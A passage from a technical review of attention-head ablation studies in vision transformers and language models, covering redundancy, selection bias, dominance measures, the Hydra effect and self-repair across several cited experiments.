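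The remedy, as in the colour test, is to measure the gain on fresh images. The experimenters did this for a group. They removed every head whose individual removal had raised the score, which comes to 63 heads by the appendix's rounded figures. On the validation set used to choose the heads, mean recall rose from 79.9 to 82.5. On a separate test set, it rose from 81.1 to 82.6. (The 81.1 here is the intact model's test score, and its match with the score after removing head 6 is a coincidence.)

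The gain shrank from 2.6 to 1.5 points, as selection bias would predict. Two larger models had test gains of 1.4 and 1.6 points. Because all three gains remained positive, at least some of the heads in each group do hurt the model's performance on this task. The gains also overlap or interfere, since the 63 individual gains on the validation set add up to about 17 points, far more than 2.6.

### Harmful for which task?

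Removing a head can improve a trained model's performance on a particular task because training minimises the loss over the whole training set, not on that task alone. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* suggests that some heads carry biases or noise from web images that don't help with the task.

The paper also has evidence against calling a head harmful in general. In a CLIP model trained on English captions, the experimenters searched combinations of heads and found a set whose removal improved retrieval of everyday photographs. They then tested the edited model on other material. On nine collections of natural images, the share of captions for which the right image came first rose from 74.8 to 77.4 percent. But on images of code, calculations and text to translate, it fell from 17.1 to 14.6 percent, and on code alone it fell from 27.7 to 20.3 percent.

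Some of the removed heads may therefore be useful for material that the selection images didn't contain. The low starting scores make the second result less certain, but a sweep on photographs can't show that a head is useless for reading code.

### How to measure whether one head dominates

A list of 144 effects doesn't by itself show whether the model depends mainly on one head. A simple measure is the top head's share of all the losses. If $\ell_h$ is the loss when head $h$ is missing, the share is

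$$D = \frac{\max_h \ell_h}{\sum_h \max(\ell_h,\, 0)}$$

If heads whose removal helps are counted as zero, the losses in the Chinese-CLIP appendix add up to 30.7 points. Head 1 in the last layer accounts for 3.7 of those points, or 12 percent, which is about 17 times an equal share among 144 heads.

An equal share is too easy a standard, though, because chance would put the top head above it even if no head had any effect. For independent normal noise centred on zero, the top head's share would be about 5 percent with 144 heads and more with fewer heads. The comparison below includes the translation encoder and one layer of Gemma 4 31B, a language model that *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reused for a control task involving a cube.

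| Sweep | Heads | Largest loss | Top head's share | Share from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-CLIP encoder | 144 | 3.7 points | 12% | 5% |
| Translation encoder | 96 | 0.53 BLEU | 21% | 6–7% |
| One layer of Gemma 4 31B | 32 | 60.0 points | 7% at most | 16% |

The top heads in the first two sweeps stand out from noise, but each accounts for less than a quarter of the total. In the Gemma layer, unusually, removing one head lowered performance by 25.9 points on average. So many heads mattered there that the top head's share is small, which shows that a head can have a large effect without being dominant.

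The share only describes the sweep. Losses from different heads don't simply add up, so a share of 12 percent doesn't mean that the head supplies 12 percent of the model's performance.

The top head's lead over the next one also has to exceed the noise. Repeating an ablation on the same frozen model and the same images normally gives the same answer, so the noise comes from the choice of images or from retraining. To estimate the noise from the choice of images, a researcher can draw 1,000 images at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculate all the losses, and do this many times. If the same head comes out on top in nearly every draw, the choice of images is unlikely to explain its lead. In Chinese-CLIP, the two most harmful removals differ by only 0.4 points in mean recall, and by three captions out of 1,000 in first places, so it is unclear which of the two heads matters more.

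Retraining can change the result by much more. *Borrowed Geometry* compared a head it had singled out in advance with a control head. In the first run, with 30 attempts at the task, removing the chosen head did 3.2 times as much damage as removing the control. Across five training seeds, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20. Removing the chosen head did more damage in all five runs, but the first run had the highest ratio. Removing any one of four heads in the layer, including the chosen one, lowered performance by more than 50 points, so the sweep gave no reason to call the chosen head uniquely important.

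### Where single heads do stand out

Small effects are common in these sweeps but not universal. In the image generator described earlier, one head stood out for objects and another for spatial relations. In the ViT that Li and colleagues studied, head 4 in the first layer had a large average effect on the final prediction.

A head can also dominate its own layer without dominating the model. In the ninth layer of Chinese-CLIP, the losses from ablating each of the 12 heads separately add up to 4.0 points, and head 2 accounts for 3.3 of them, or more than 80 percent. Head 11 accounts for about 70 percent of the losses in the fourth layer. Both shares are well above the third or so that the top head of 12 would get from noise alone. In the last layer, where ablating any one of seven heads causes a loss of at least a point, the top head's share is only 27 percent.

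These two heads would be good candidates for a test like the colour-and-shape one. The sweep measured only retrieval, so it shows that the model retrieves worse without them, but not what information they carry.

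## Why does the loss of one head usually change so little?

In the Chinese-CLIP sweep, more than three-quarters of the removals changed the score by 0.3 points or less. An effect can be this small even if nothing later in the model reacts to the removal. Many heads may share the work, two heads may carry the same information, or the score may ignore changes that don't alter an answer. The task may also be too easy to need the head, or the head may be idle. Several of these causes can apply to the same head. (Later layers can also actively compensate, which is a separate mechanism.)

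### Many heads with small shares

Suppose that 12 heads each add 0.5 to the logit margin for a photograph, and nothing else affects it. The margin $m$ is then 6.0. With only two classes, the probability of the correct class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

which gives 99.75 percent. Removing one head lowers the margin to 5.5 and the probability to 99.59 percent, and the label stays the same. Even with 11 heads gone, the model would still choose the correct class, with a probability of 62 percent.

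Every head in this example is useful, and no head can replace another. Removing one leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the log loss, $-\ln p$, by about 65 percent, from 0.0025 to 0.0041.

The same removal can change the answer on a harder photograph. If a misleading background subtracts 5.7 from the margin, the intact model is right by only 0.3. Removing one head lowers the margin to −0.2, so the model gets the answer wrong.

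*Chop Chop BERT* (2021) reports that most heads within a layer of VisualBERT, a model that answers questions about images, had about the same influence on accuracy. When all but the best head were removed from one layer at a time, the remaining head was enough for some types of question in some layers. For questions about colours or activities, almost no single head could replace its whole layer. If the heads in a layer were copies of one another, any one should have been enough, so for these questions the heads each seem to do part of what the layer does.

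### Two heads with the same information

Now suppose that heads A and B each write a 1 into the residual stream when they detect red, and that a later MLP adds $2 \times \min(A + B,\, 1)$ to the margin for "red". The MLP adds 2 when both heads are present, still adds 2 when one is missing, and adds nothing when both are missing.

Removing one head doesn't change the MLP's output, so nothing has compensated for the loss. Without the cap at 1, removing one head would halve the MLP's contribution, because each head would supply half of it. Removing a duplicated head usually has no effect on harder images either, unless the other copy fails on them. For example, if B misses red in dim light, removing A will matter in dim photographs.

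Researchers can easily infer duplication from too little evidence. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines three heads in a chest X-ray model that were suspected of carrying a shortcut linked to annotations. Setting the most suspect head to zero changed the prediction for 5.0 percent of 200 images, and images with the shortcut were no more affected than normal ones. The experimenters reasoned that the shortcut was either weak or duplicated, so they removed all three heads. This changed 10.0 percent of predictions, which they took as confirmation that the signal was spread over several heads.

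But removing all the copies of a shortcut should mainly change predictions for images that contain it. Removing the three heads changed 9.8 percent of predictions for those images, compared with 11.7 percent for normal images. We would expect the same result if none of the three heads carried the shortcut.

### Losses that don't change the answer

Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. If removing a head lowers every margin by $\delta$, the model starts to misclassify exactly those images whose margins were between 0 and $\delta$. For example, if 1 percent of the test images have margins between 0 and 0.5, removing a head that contributes 0.5 to every margin lowers accuracy by one percentage point. On a test set with more images in that range, the same head would look more important.

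Studies that prune individual weights rather than heads support this explanation. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruned image classifiers were more sensitive than unpruned ones to corrupted images and to natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022), the images on which pruning did the most harm tended to be atypical examples of their class, some with wrong or ambiguous labels, and the images on which it helped most were also atypical. A small disturbance would produce this pattern if it pushed borderline images across the decision boundary in both directions.

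### Tasks that don't need the head

A head may carry information that no other head supplies and still be unnecessary for the task. Suppose a model has to tell strawberries from blueberries. A colour head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's margin over the other, and other heads add 4.0 for shape and texture. Without the colour head, the margin is still 4.0, so the model still answers correctly. But if a photograph is so blurred that shape and texture contribute nothing, removing the colour head reduces the margin to zero, and the model can no longer tell the two fruits apart.

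Ordinary photographs contain many such alternative cues. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet stays stable when up to half of its tokens are missing.

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) measured how much a small vision transformer gains from attention as a whole. The model has 36 heads and classifies images from 100 ImageNet classes by averaging over its patches, so it can work without attention. A version trained without attention reached 69.2 percent accuracy, and the standard version reached 78.2 percent. All 36 heads together therefore add 9 points, an average of 0.25 points each. This shows that the task leaves little for attention to contribute, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing heads from the standard version, whose other layers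 have learned to rely on them.

### Heads that add almost nothing

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can output almost nothing by attending to tokens with small value vectors. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports heads in BERT that put almost all their attention on punctuation and separator tokens with small value vectors, and so add little to the residual stream.

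Bondarenko and colleagues saw something similar in the last layer of a small vision transformer. One head there put most of its attention on a few uninformative patches, such as ones in the background, and these had smaller values than the other patches. The values weren't as close to zero as in BERT, so the head may still have some effect on the output. The researchers didn't test this by removing the head.

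Whether a head is idle also depends on the data. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues on three heads of the language model Llama-2-7B. The effect of setting a head to zero could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, a site for computer code. Zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not change the loss there. By the same logic, a vision transformer head that looks idle on photographs could matter for diagrams.

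### What each cause predicts

The causes predict different results when a researcher removes a single head:

| Cause | Margin | Accuracy | Harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared contributions | Falls a little on most images | Hardly changes | More answers change, because margins are smaller |
| Duplication | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Little change, unless the other copy fails |
| Threshold | Can fall a lot | Changes only where the margin crosses zero | More answers change |
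| Easy task | Falls but stays well above zero | Hardly changes | Large loss where other cues are missing or misleading |
| Idle head | Doesn't change | Doesn't change | No change, unless the new images activate the head |

A threshold can hide a loss that comes from shared contributions or an easy task, so these three causes often occur together. Margins can help distinguish them from the other two causes. If the margin doesn't change even on hard images, the head is probably duplicated or idle.

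### When the image contradicts what the model knows

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) compared removing single heads with removing groups of heads on the same images. They studied five vision-language models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, using pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked the models what colour the strawberry in the picture is and what colour a strawberry usually is.

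The models often answered "blue" to both questions. They got the second question right at least 91 percent of the time for objects in their normal colours, but only 18 to 56 percent of the time for recoloured objects. The experimenters therefore analysed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures, depending on the model.

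To find the heads that bring in remembered knowledge, they ran each model on both questions with the same picture and swapped one head's output at a time between the two runs. They selected the heads whose swaps moved the answer most towards the other run's answer. Then they set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token, where the model produces its answer, first one at a time and then all together. These heads are in the text-generating part of the system, not the image encoder, and the study doesn't cover how the model processes image tokens.

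The last three columns give the percentage of answers that switched from one colour to the other:

| Model | Heads in group | Heads in total | "Usually" answers, top single head removed | "Usually" answers, group removed | Answers about the picture, group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 576 | 41.1 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 784 | 9.4 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 1,024 | 26.2 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
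| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 208 | 58.7 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 672 | 18.1 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the group of 21 heads flipped 145 of 212 answers about the usual colour. For 85.5 percent of those 145, removing just one of the heads was never enough to flip the answer. PaliGemma 3B depended much more on a single head. Removing its group of eight heads flipped 116 of 121 answers, and head 7 in layer 15 alone accounted for 60.3 percent of that effect. Removing just one head was never enough for only 35.3 percent of the flipped answers.

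The total number of heads doesn't explain the difference. LLaVA-NeXT has more heads than Qwen-VL 7B, but its top head has nearly three times the effect.

Even where the effect was spread across heads, removing one head lowered the margin of the remembered colour by 0.2 to 1.7. Each head therefore contributes something that the others don't fully replace. The results would be well explained if the heads' contributions add up and the output changes only when the total falls below a threshold, although the experiment can't rule out that later layers also compensated for part of the loss.

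General damage probably doesn't explain the group effect, because the models could still name the colour in the picture. The experimenters chose and tested the heads on the same pictures, which creates some risk of selection bias. To check this, they repeated the selection on four-fifths of the pictures at a time and got exactly the same group in 19 of 25 runs.

They repeated the whole procedure on a second set of odd images, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Removing the group changed 38 to 59 percent of the answers based on general knowledge and 4 to 14 percent of those based on the image. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable images, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

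These heads are easier to detect when the picture shows an object in the wrong colour. When a strawberry is red, the picture and the model's knowledge both support the answer "red", so the model would probably answer correctly without the heads. An ablation sweep on ordinary photographs could easily miss them.

In another experiment, Lietzow and colleagues looked for heads that carry the colour in the picture. They kept the question fixed and swapped head outputs between the normal and recoloured versions of an object. Removing the heads they found changed between 1.8 and 40.6 percent of answers about the picture, depending on the model. This is well below the 68 percent or more for the usual colour, so the visible colour may reach the answer through more heads.

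### What does training contribute?

Some training methods deliberately make a network less dependent on any one part. Dropout does this by switching off random units. Stochastic depth, from *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016), applies the idea to whole layers, skipping a random set at each training step and using the full network once training ends.

*Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (Korol, Beck and Castrillon, 2025) compares two versions of ResNet-110, a convolutional image classifier, one trained with stochastic depth and the other trained normally. Averaged over 500 choices of which blocks to skip, the stochastic-depth version kept much more of its accuracy. Accuracy also depended on which blocks were skipped. With 37 of 54 skipped, it differed by almost 50 percentage points between the best and worst choices.

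But Veit and colleagues found that residual networks withstand the removal of layers even when trained without stochastic depth, while convolutional networks without skip connections do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which cites this work, reports a similar result for a language model, in which removing any layer except the first had almost no effect. Part of the tolerance therefore seems to come from the residual stream, which carries a token's contents past a missing layer.

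The rest of the training recipe matters too. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, compared ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, which have the same architecture. ViT-Base lost 7 points of accuracy when they removed a single block, and they could remove about twice as many blocks from DeiT-Base before its accuracy collapsed. DeiT-Base was trained on less data but with stronger augmentation and regularisation, and the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

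*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) also found that vision transformers pretrained on large datasets were less robust to missing layers. Yet the largest DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, kept 98.4 percent of its accuracy in Viespoli and Nanni's tests after losing 10 of its 40 blocks. Its greater depth may outweigh any effect of the data. The 2021 study found that larger models are more robust, but training can also differ with size. For example, the recipe in *Co-training $2^L$ Submodels for Visual Recognition* (2022) uses a layer-skipping rate of 0.05 for a small ViT and 0.6 for a huge one.

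Viespoli and Nanni suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may leave little redundancy. Their only distilled model, a DINOv3, was also the only one whose median accuracy was below the intact model's at every level of pruning, even with a newly trained classifier. However, Yun and Ro found many redundant heads in the later layers of a DeiT distilled from convolutional networks, so distillation doesn't always have this effect.

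All these comparisons except Yun and Ro's concern whole layers or blocks. The most direct evidence about single heads comes from a translation model. In *Scheduled DropHead*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) switched off whole heads at random during training, then found the head in each layer whose removal did the most harm. In the encoder, removing that head lowered BLEU by an average of 0.28, compared with 0.47 after normal training. For the heads through which the decoder attends to the encoder's output, the drop was 0.70, compared with 1.05 after normal training.

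The intact model also translated better, scoring 29.4 BLEU instead of 28.7. Training can therefore change how much a model depends on its most important heads, even when the architecture and task stay the same. No comparable measurement seems to exist for single heads in a vision transformer.

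## Do other heads compensate when one is removed?

Compensation means that another component changes its output because a head is missing. Removing a head can also seem harmless without compensation, when other heads share or duplicate its function or when the task is easy. Whether a component can compensate depends on its position in the model.

### Which components can react?

Suppose an experimenter removes head 5 in layer 9 of a ViT-Base. The other eleven heads in that layer run in parallel with head 5, so their outputs stay the same. Only later components can change their outputs in response: the MLP in layer 9, the 36 heads and three MLPs in layers 10 to 12, and the final normalisation.

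Within a single pass, the remaining heads of a layer can't take over the work of a removed head. If one of them seems to cover for it, that head was already supplying the information before the removal. Some accounts of compensation overlook this. For example, *Momentum Attention* (2026) suggests that the remaining heads share out the missing head's work, much as current redistributes in an electrical circuit.

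Sibling heads can change in two other situations. A model that writes a caption runs once per word, so if the removal alters one word, every head receives a different input on the next run. Retraining the model after the removal can also change any of its weights.

Lietzow and colleagues call an answer "compensated" if it flips only when they remove a whole group of heads. This can happen without the remaining heads reacting to a removal, so "compensated" in a paper doesn't always refer to such a reaction.

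### How to measure self-repair

Self-repair is the gap between the loss that a head's direct effect predicts and the loss that actually occurs. If $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ are the two changes in the logit margin, with losses negative, then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

Rushing and Nanda use this definition with the score of the correct next word in place of the margin. These invented cases show what it counts:

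| Removed head | Direct effect | Total effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a small share that nothing replaces | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Duplicates a signal that a later MLP needs only once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses most of its effect to later compensation | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Marks edges that later heads need | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Passive redundancy scores zero because no later component changes its contribution. The negative value in the last row means later components did worse without the head, an effect Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

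The measure suits heads that write directly to the output. If later layers made up for half of the damage from losing the edge-marking head, the measure would show only the net damage. Rushing and Nanda list this focus on direct effects as a strong limitation of their study.

### Normalisation repairs part of the loss on its own

Some self-repair needs no later head or MLP. Suppose the class token, just before the final normalisation, has 6 units along the direction of the correct class and 8 units at right angles to it. One head supplies 3 of the 6 units. In simplified form, normalisation divides the token by its length:

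$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2}} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60$$

Without the head, 3 units remain along the class direction. If the model still divided by 10, the score would be 0.30. But the token is now shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number:

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 8^2}} \approx \frac{3}{8.54} \approx 0.35$$

The direct effect predicts a loss of 0.30, but the actual loss is about 0.25 because normalisation offsets about 17 percent of the predicted loss. If sibling heads supply the remaining 3 units, each of those units now contributes more to the score, even though the siblings' outputs have not changed.

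The size of this repair depends on what replaces the head's output. If the experimenter replaces the output with a vector of length 3 in an unrelated direction, as resampling might, the token's length falls only to 9.06, the score is 0.33, and the repair is about 10 percent. Rushing and Nanda saw a similar ordering for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Among the tokens where this head contributed most, the normalisation divisor shrank on all of them after zeroing, on 98.75 percent after mean ablation, and on 90.66 percent after resampling.

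Apart from constant bias terms, the final normalisation multiplies every class score by the same factor, so it can reduce the loss of margin but can't change which class scores highest. The normalisation steps before later heads and MLPs can do more harm because they alter what those components compute.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effect of each later layer changed.

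In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 and found that attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the model's preferred answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The late MLPs also contributed to the recovery. They tended to lower the score of the preferred answer in the intact model, but lowered it less when the attention layer was removed. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a component that adds $x$ to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, although the first component's direct effect is $x$.

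When McGrath and colleagues removed a middle layer, later attention layers contributed more and the MLPs' opposition weakened, which together made up for about 70 percent of the loss. The MLPs' share of the response grew with the depth of the removed layer, and they accounted for almost all of it when layer 23 of 32 was removed. On average, the repair was incomplete for every layer after the thirteenth.

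Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes models to compensate for removed components. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied compensated even though it was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, so neither is necessary. They suggest that training may sometimes damage a component by accident, which would favour models that can work around the damage, but they call this conjecture. They removed whole attention layers and left individual heads to later work.

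### Removing single heads from language models

Rushing and Nanda ran that test on ordinary text. They resampled each head in Pythia-1B in turn across a million tokens, measured the score of the correct next word, and repeated the experiment on other models. To avoid averaging over text where a head does nothing, they also looked at the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, mostly partial.

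Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed this repair. In this model, the attention and MLP steps of each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows a last-layer head, and the repair must come from there. Across many layers and several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100 percent to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

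They traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the MLPs. These neurons normally opposed the head's contribution, but did so less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. But the neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens.

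The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

One speculative explanation for this compensation is that several heads at different depths may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to act may leave a signal that the job is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. Consistent with this idea, some heads weaken when they receive extra copies of their own output. However, other heads don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous word.

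### What happens when the backups can't change?

A stronger test of compensation is to remove some heads while freezing the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact run. If the backups were compensating by changing their outputs, performance drops further than it does without freezing. Freezing makes no difference if they were only duplicating information, because their outputs weren't changing anyway.

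Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Three "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much more each remaining head mattered once the name-movers were gone:

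$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the name-movers} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with them}$$

A head scores zero if it is equally important in both situations or never matters. If one of the eight known backups and one other head are picked at random, the backup has the higher score about 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached about 67 percent. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score no longer distinguished the backups, so general disturbance doesn't explain the result. Freezing the high-scoring heads after removing the name-movers sharply reduced the margin, as we would expect if those heads had been reacting to the removal.

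Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of sentence to divide the repair into parts. Besides heads that retrieve the right name, these models have suppressor heads, which lower the score of whatever name the model is about to give. If $D$ is the direct contribution that the removed heads made and $H$ is the loss at the output, then

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

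Here $R$ is the relief from weaker suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97. Suppressor heads accounted for 0.32 of this, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for nearly all the rest.

They also compared Pythia models of different sizes, removing enough retrieval heads from each to take out a similar direct contribution. Then they froze the backups, and finally the backups and suppressors together:

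| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model recovered the whole loss, and its margin rose slightly. Most of its loss appeared only when the suppressors were prevented from weakening. The largest model recovered about a third of the loss. In the two larger models in the table, the loss with everything frozen was greater than the contribution removed, so some other components were doing worse while the backups compensated.

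These experiments removed several heads at once and used sentences built from templates. They show that the amount of repair can differ greatly between models of the same family, so a figure such as 70 percent from one model is a poor estimate for another.

### Is self-repair just opposition that goes away?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. Some later components, they say, oppose an earlier one all the time, and removing the earlier component ends this opposition, which looks like a repair.

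To test this, they weakened a signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They gave four language models pairs of statements that were identical except that one was true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these the core. For a pair of statements, let $a$ and $a'$ be the core neuron's values on the statement being tested and on its partner, and let $m$ be their midpoint. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

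$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict is then roughly a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component's contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the signal falls. On true statements, one neuron in the language model Gemma has a slope of −0.73 and an intercept of −0.33. It therefore contributes about −1.06 in the intact model, which counts against the right answer. It contributes −0.33 when the core's signal is removed (a dose of 0) and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the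 intact model with a dose of 0 would record a repair of 0.73.

Of 81 neurons and similar small components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for components whose input weights pointed in a similar direction to the core's output, so the weights alone helped predict which components would respond.

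Ahmad and colleagues then tried the name task in GPT-2 small, with two name-mover heads as the core. Seven of the ten known heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The main suppressor head had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest slope was −0.13. They left out two sibling heads because changes to the core can't reach them.

Variation in the dose could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because replacing a head with its mean removes a different fraction of the signal for each prompt. For one of the two name-movers, mean ablation gave a typical dose near 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 percent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for the other name-mover. The straight line no longer holds outside that range.

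The evidence for a straight line is weaker than the word "law" implies. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues report in their appendix that, within the normal range, a quadratic curve predicted the held-out points much better than the line did. They conclude that the response is smooth and, to a first approximation, linear. Each point is also an average over hundreds of prompts, so the slope could look smooth even if every prompt switched suddenly at a different dose.

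A negative slope also doesn't show that a component was opposing the core before the signal was removed. A component with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 when the signal is gone. Most people would call that a dormant backup, but it fits the equation perfectly. The equation describes how much a component responds, and different mechanisms could produce the same response.

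Normalisation is another reason to doubt that self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to it, well below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30 percent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because deleting a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while moving a neuron towards its value on the opposite statement need not. Gupta and colleagues found that suppressors, backups and normalisation all contributed in the same model. The dose law may describe both suppressors and backups, but it doesn't cover normalisation. It also comes from only one true-or-false task and one name task, so the earlier conclusion that self-repair has several causes still seems safer.

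### Has anyone measured self-repair in a vision transformer?

No published study seems to have measured self-repair after removing a single head from a vision transformer. Several vision papers mention self-repair as an explanation, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing this question in *Decoding Vision Transformers*. They turn one head's direct contribution into a picture, using a large CLIP encoder with 48 layers of 16 heads. They run the encoder on random noise, then shift one head's output in the direction of its output on a real image, by 100 times the difference between the two outputs. They keep every later head and MLP at its output for the noise. An image generator then converts the encoder's final output into a picture.

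To check these pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues removed heads and measured how much the encoder's output changed. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the original image tended to change the output more, but removing some of these heads had little effect. They write that this variation "likely reflects the Hydra effect". They didn't compare later components before and after the removal, or freeze them, so they didn't test this explanation.

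Another possible explanation is that the head normally contributes little. The hundredfold push makes even a tiny contribution large, so a head that writes a small amount in the right direction could produce a convincing picture. Removing that head would then change little, even if nothing else compensated. Passive redundancy and errors from the image generator are also possible explanations.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* cites self-repair in language models as a reason ordinary ablation can hide what a neuron does, but it doesn't measure repair in CLIP. The tolerance for missing layers reported in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* could come from either redundancy or repair.

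Some indirect evidence comes from *From Edges to Depth* (2026), which studies how a vision transformer represents distance from the camera. The experimenters changed the model's depth signal in one layer, by swapping a single direction of the residual stream, and followed the effect through later layers. After a change at layer 8, 76 percent of the effect remained one layer later and 18 percent at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, only 12 percent remained one layer later. They concluded that later layers partly overwrite the depth signal and compute it again from the rest of the representation.

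If so, a vision transformer can restore information that an experimenter has altered, as self-repair requires. But the effect could also fade because later layers represent depth in a different direction from the one the experimenters swapped. The study also altered a residual-stream direction that many heads may share, so it can't show how the model responds to a missing head.

It is hard to say how much of the language-model evidence should carry over to vision transformers. The final normalisation works the same way in both, so its part of the repair should occur whenever removing a head shortens the class token vector. Suppressor heads may not carry over, because they stop a language model from repeating a name it has just read, and an image classifier has no obvious need for that.

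It would be straightforward to measure self-repair directly in a ViT-Base by computing each head's direct effect on the logit margin, removing each head in turn to find its total effect, and taking the difference between the two. Freezing the later heads, the later MLPs and the final normalisation in separate runs would show where any repair comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects in CLIP, and the Chinese-CLIP sweep measured the total effects of weakening each head, but combining their results would require the same model, images, replacement and score.

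### Compensation after retraining

Once training resumes, compensation is no longer limited to later layers. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* shows how well DINOv2 can do with most of its heads gone. The method learns which heads to keep while the model trains, then removes the others and continues training. In one version, the model trains to classify images (fine-tuning). In the other, it trains to reproduce the internal outputs of the original DINOv2 (distillation). These are some of the ImageNet accuracies, in percent:

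| Heads kept | ViT-Small, distilled | ViT-Base, distilled | ViT-Base, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (72 or 144) | 80.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 48 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| 24 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 74.8 |
| 12 | 71.8 | 77.5 | 64.3 |
| 6 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 58.8 |

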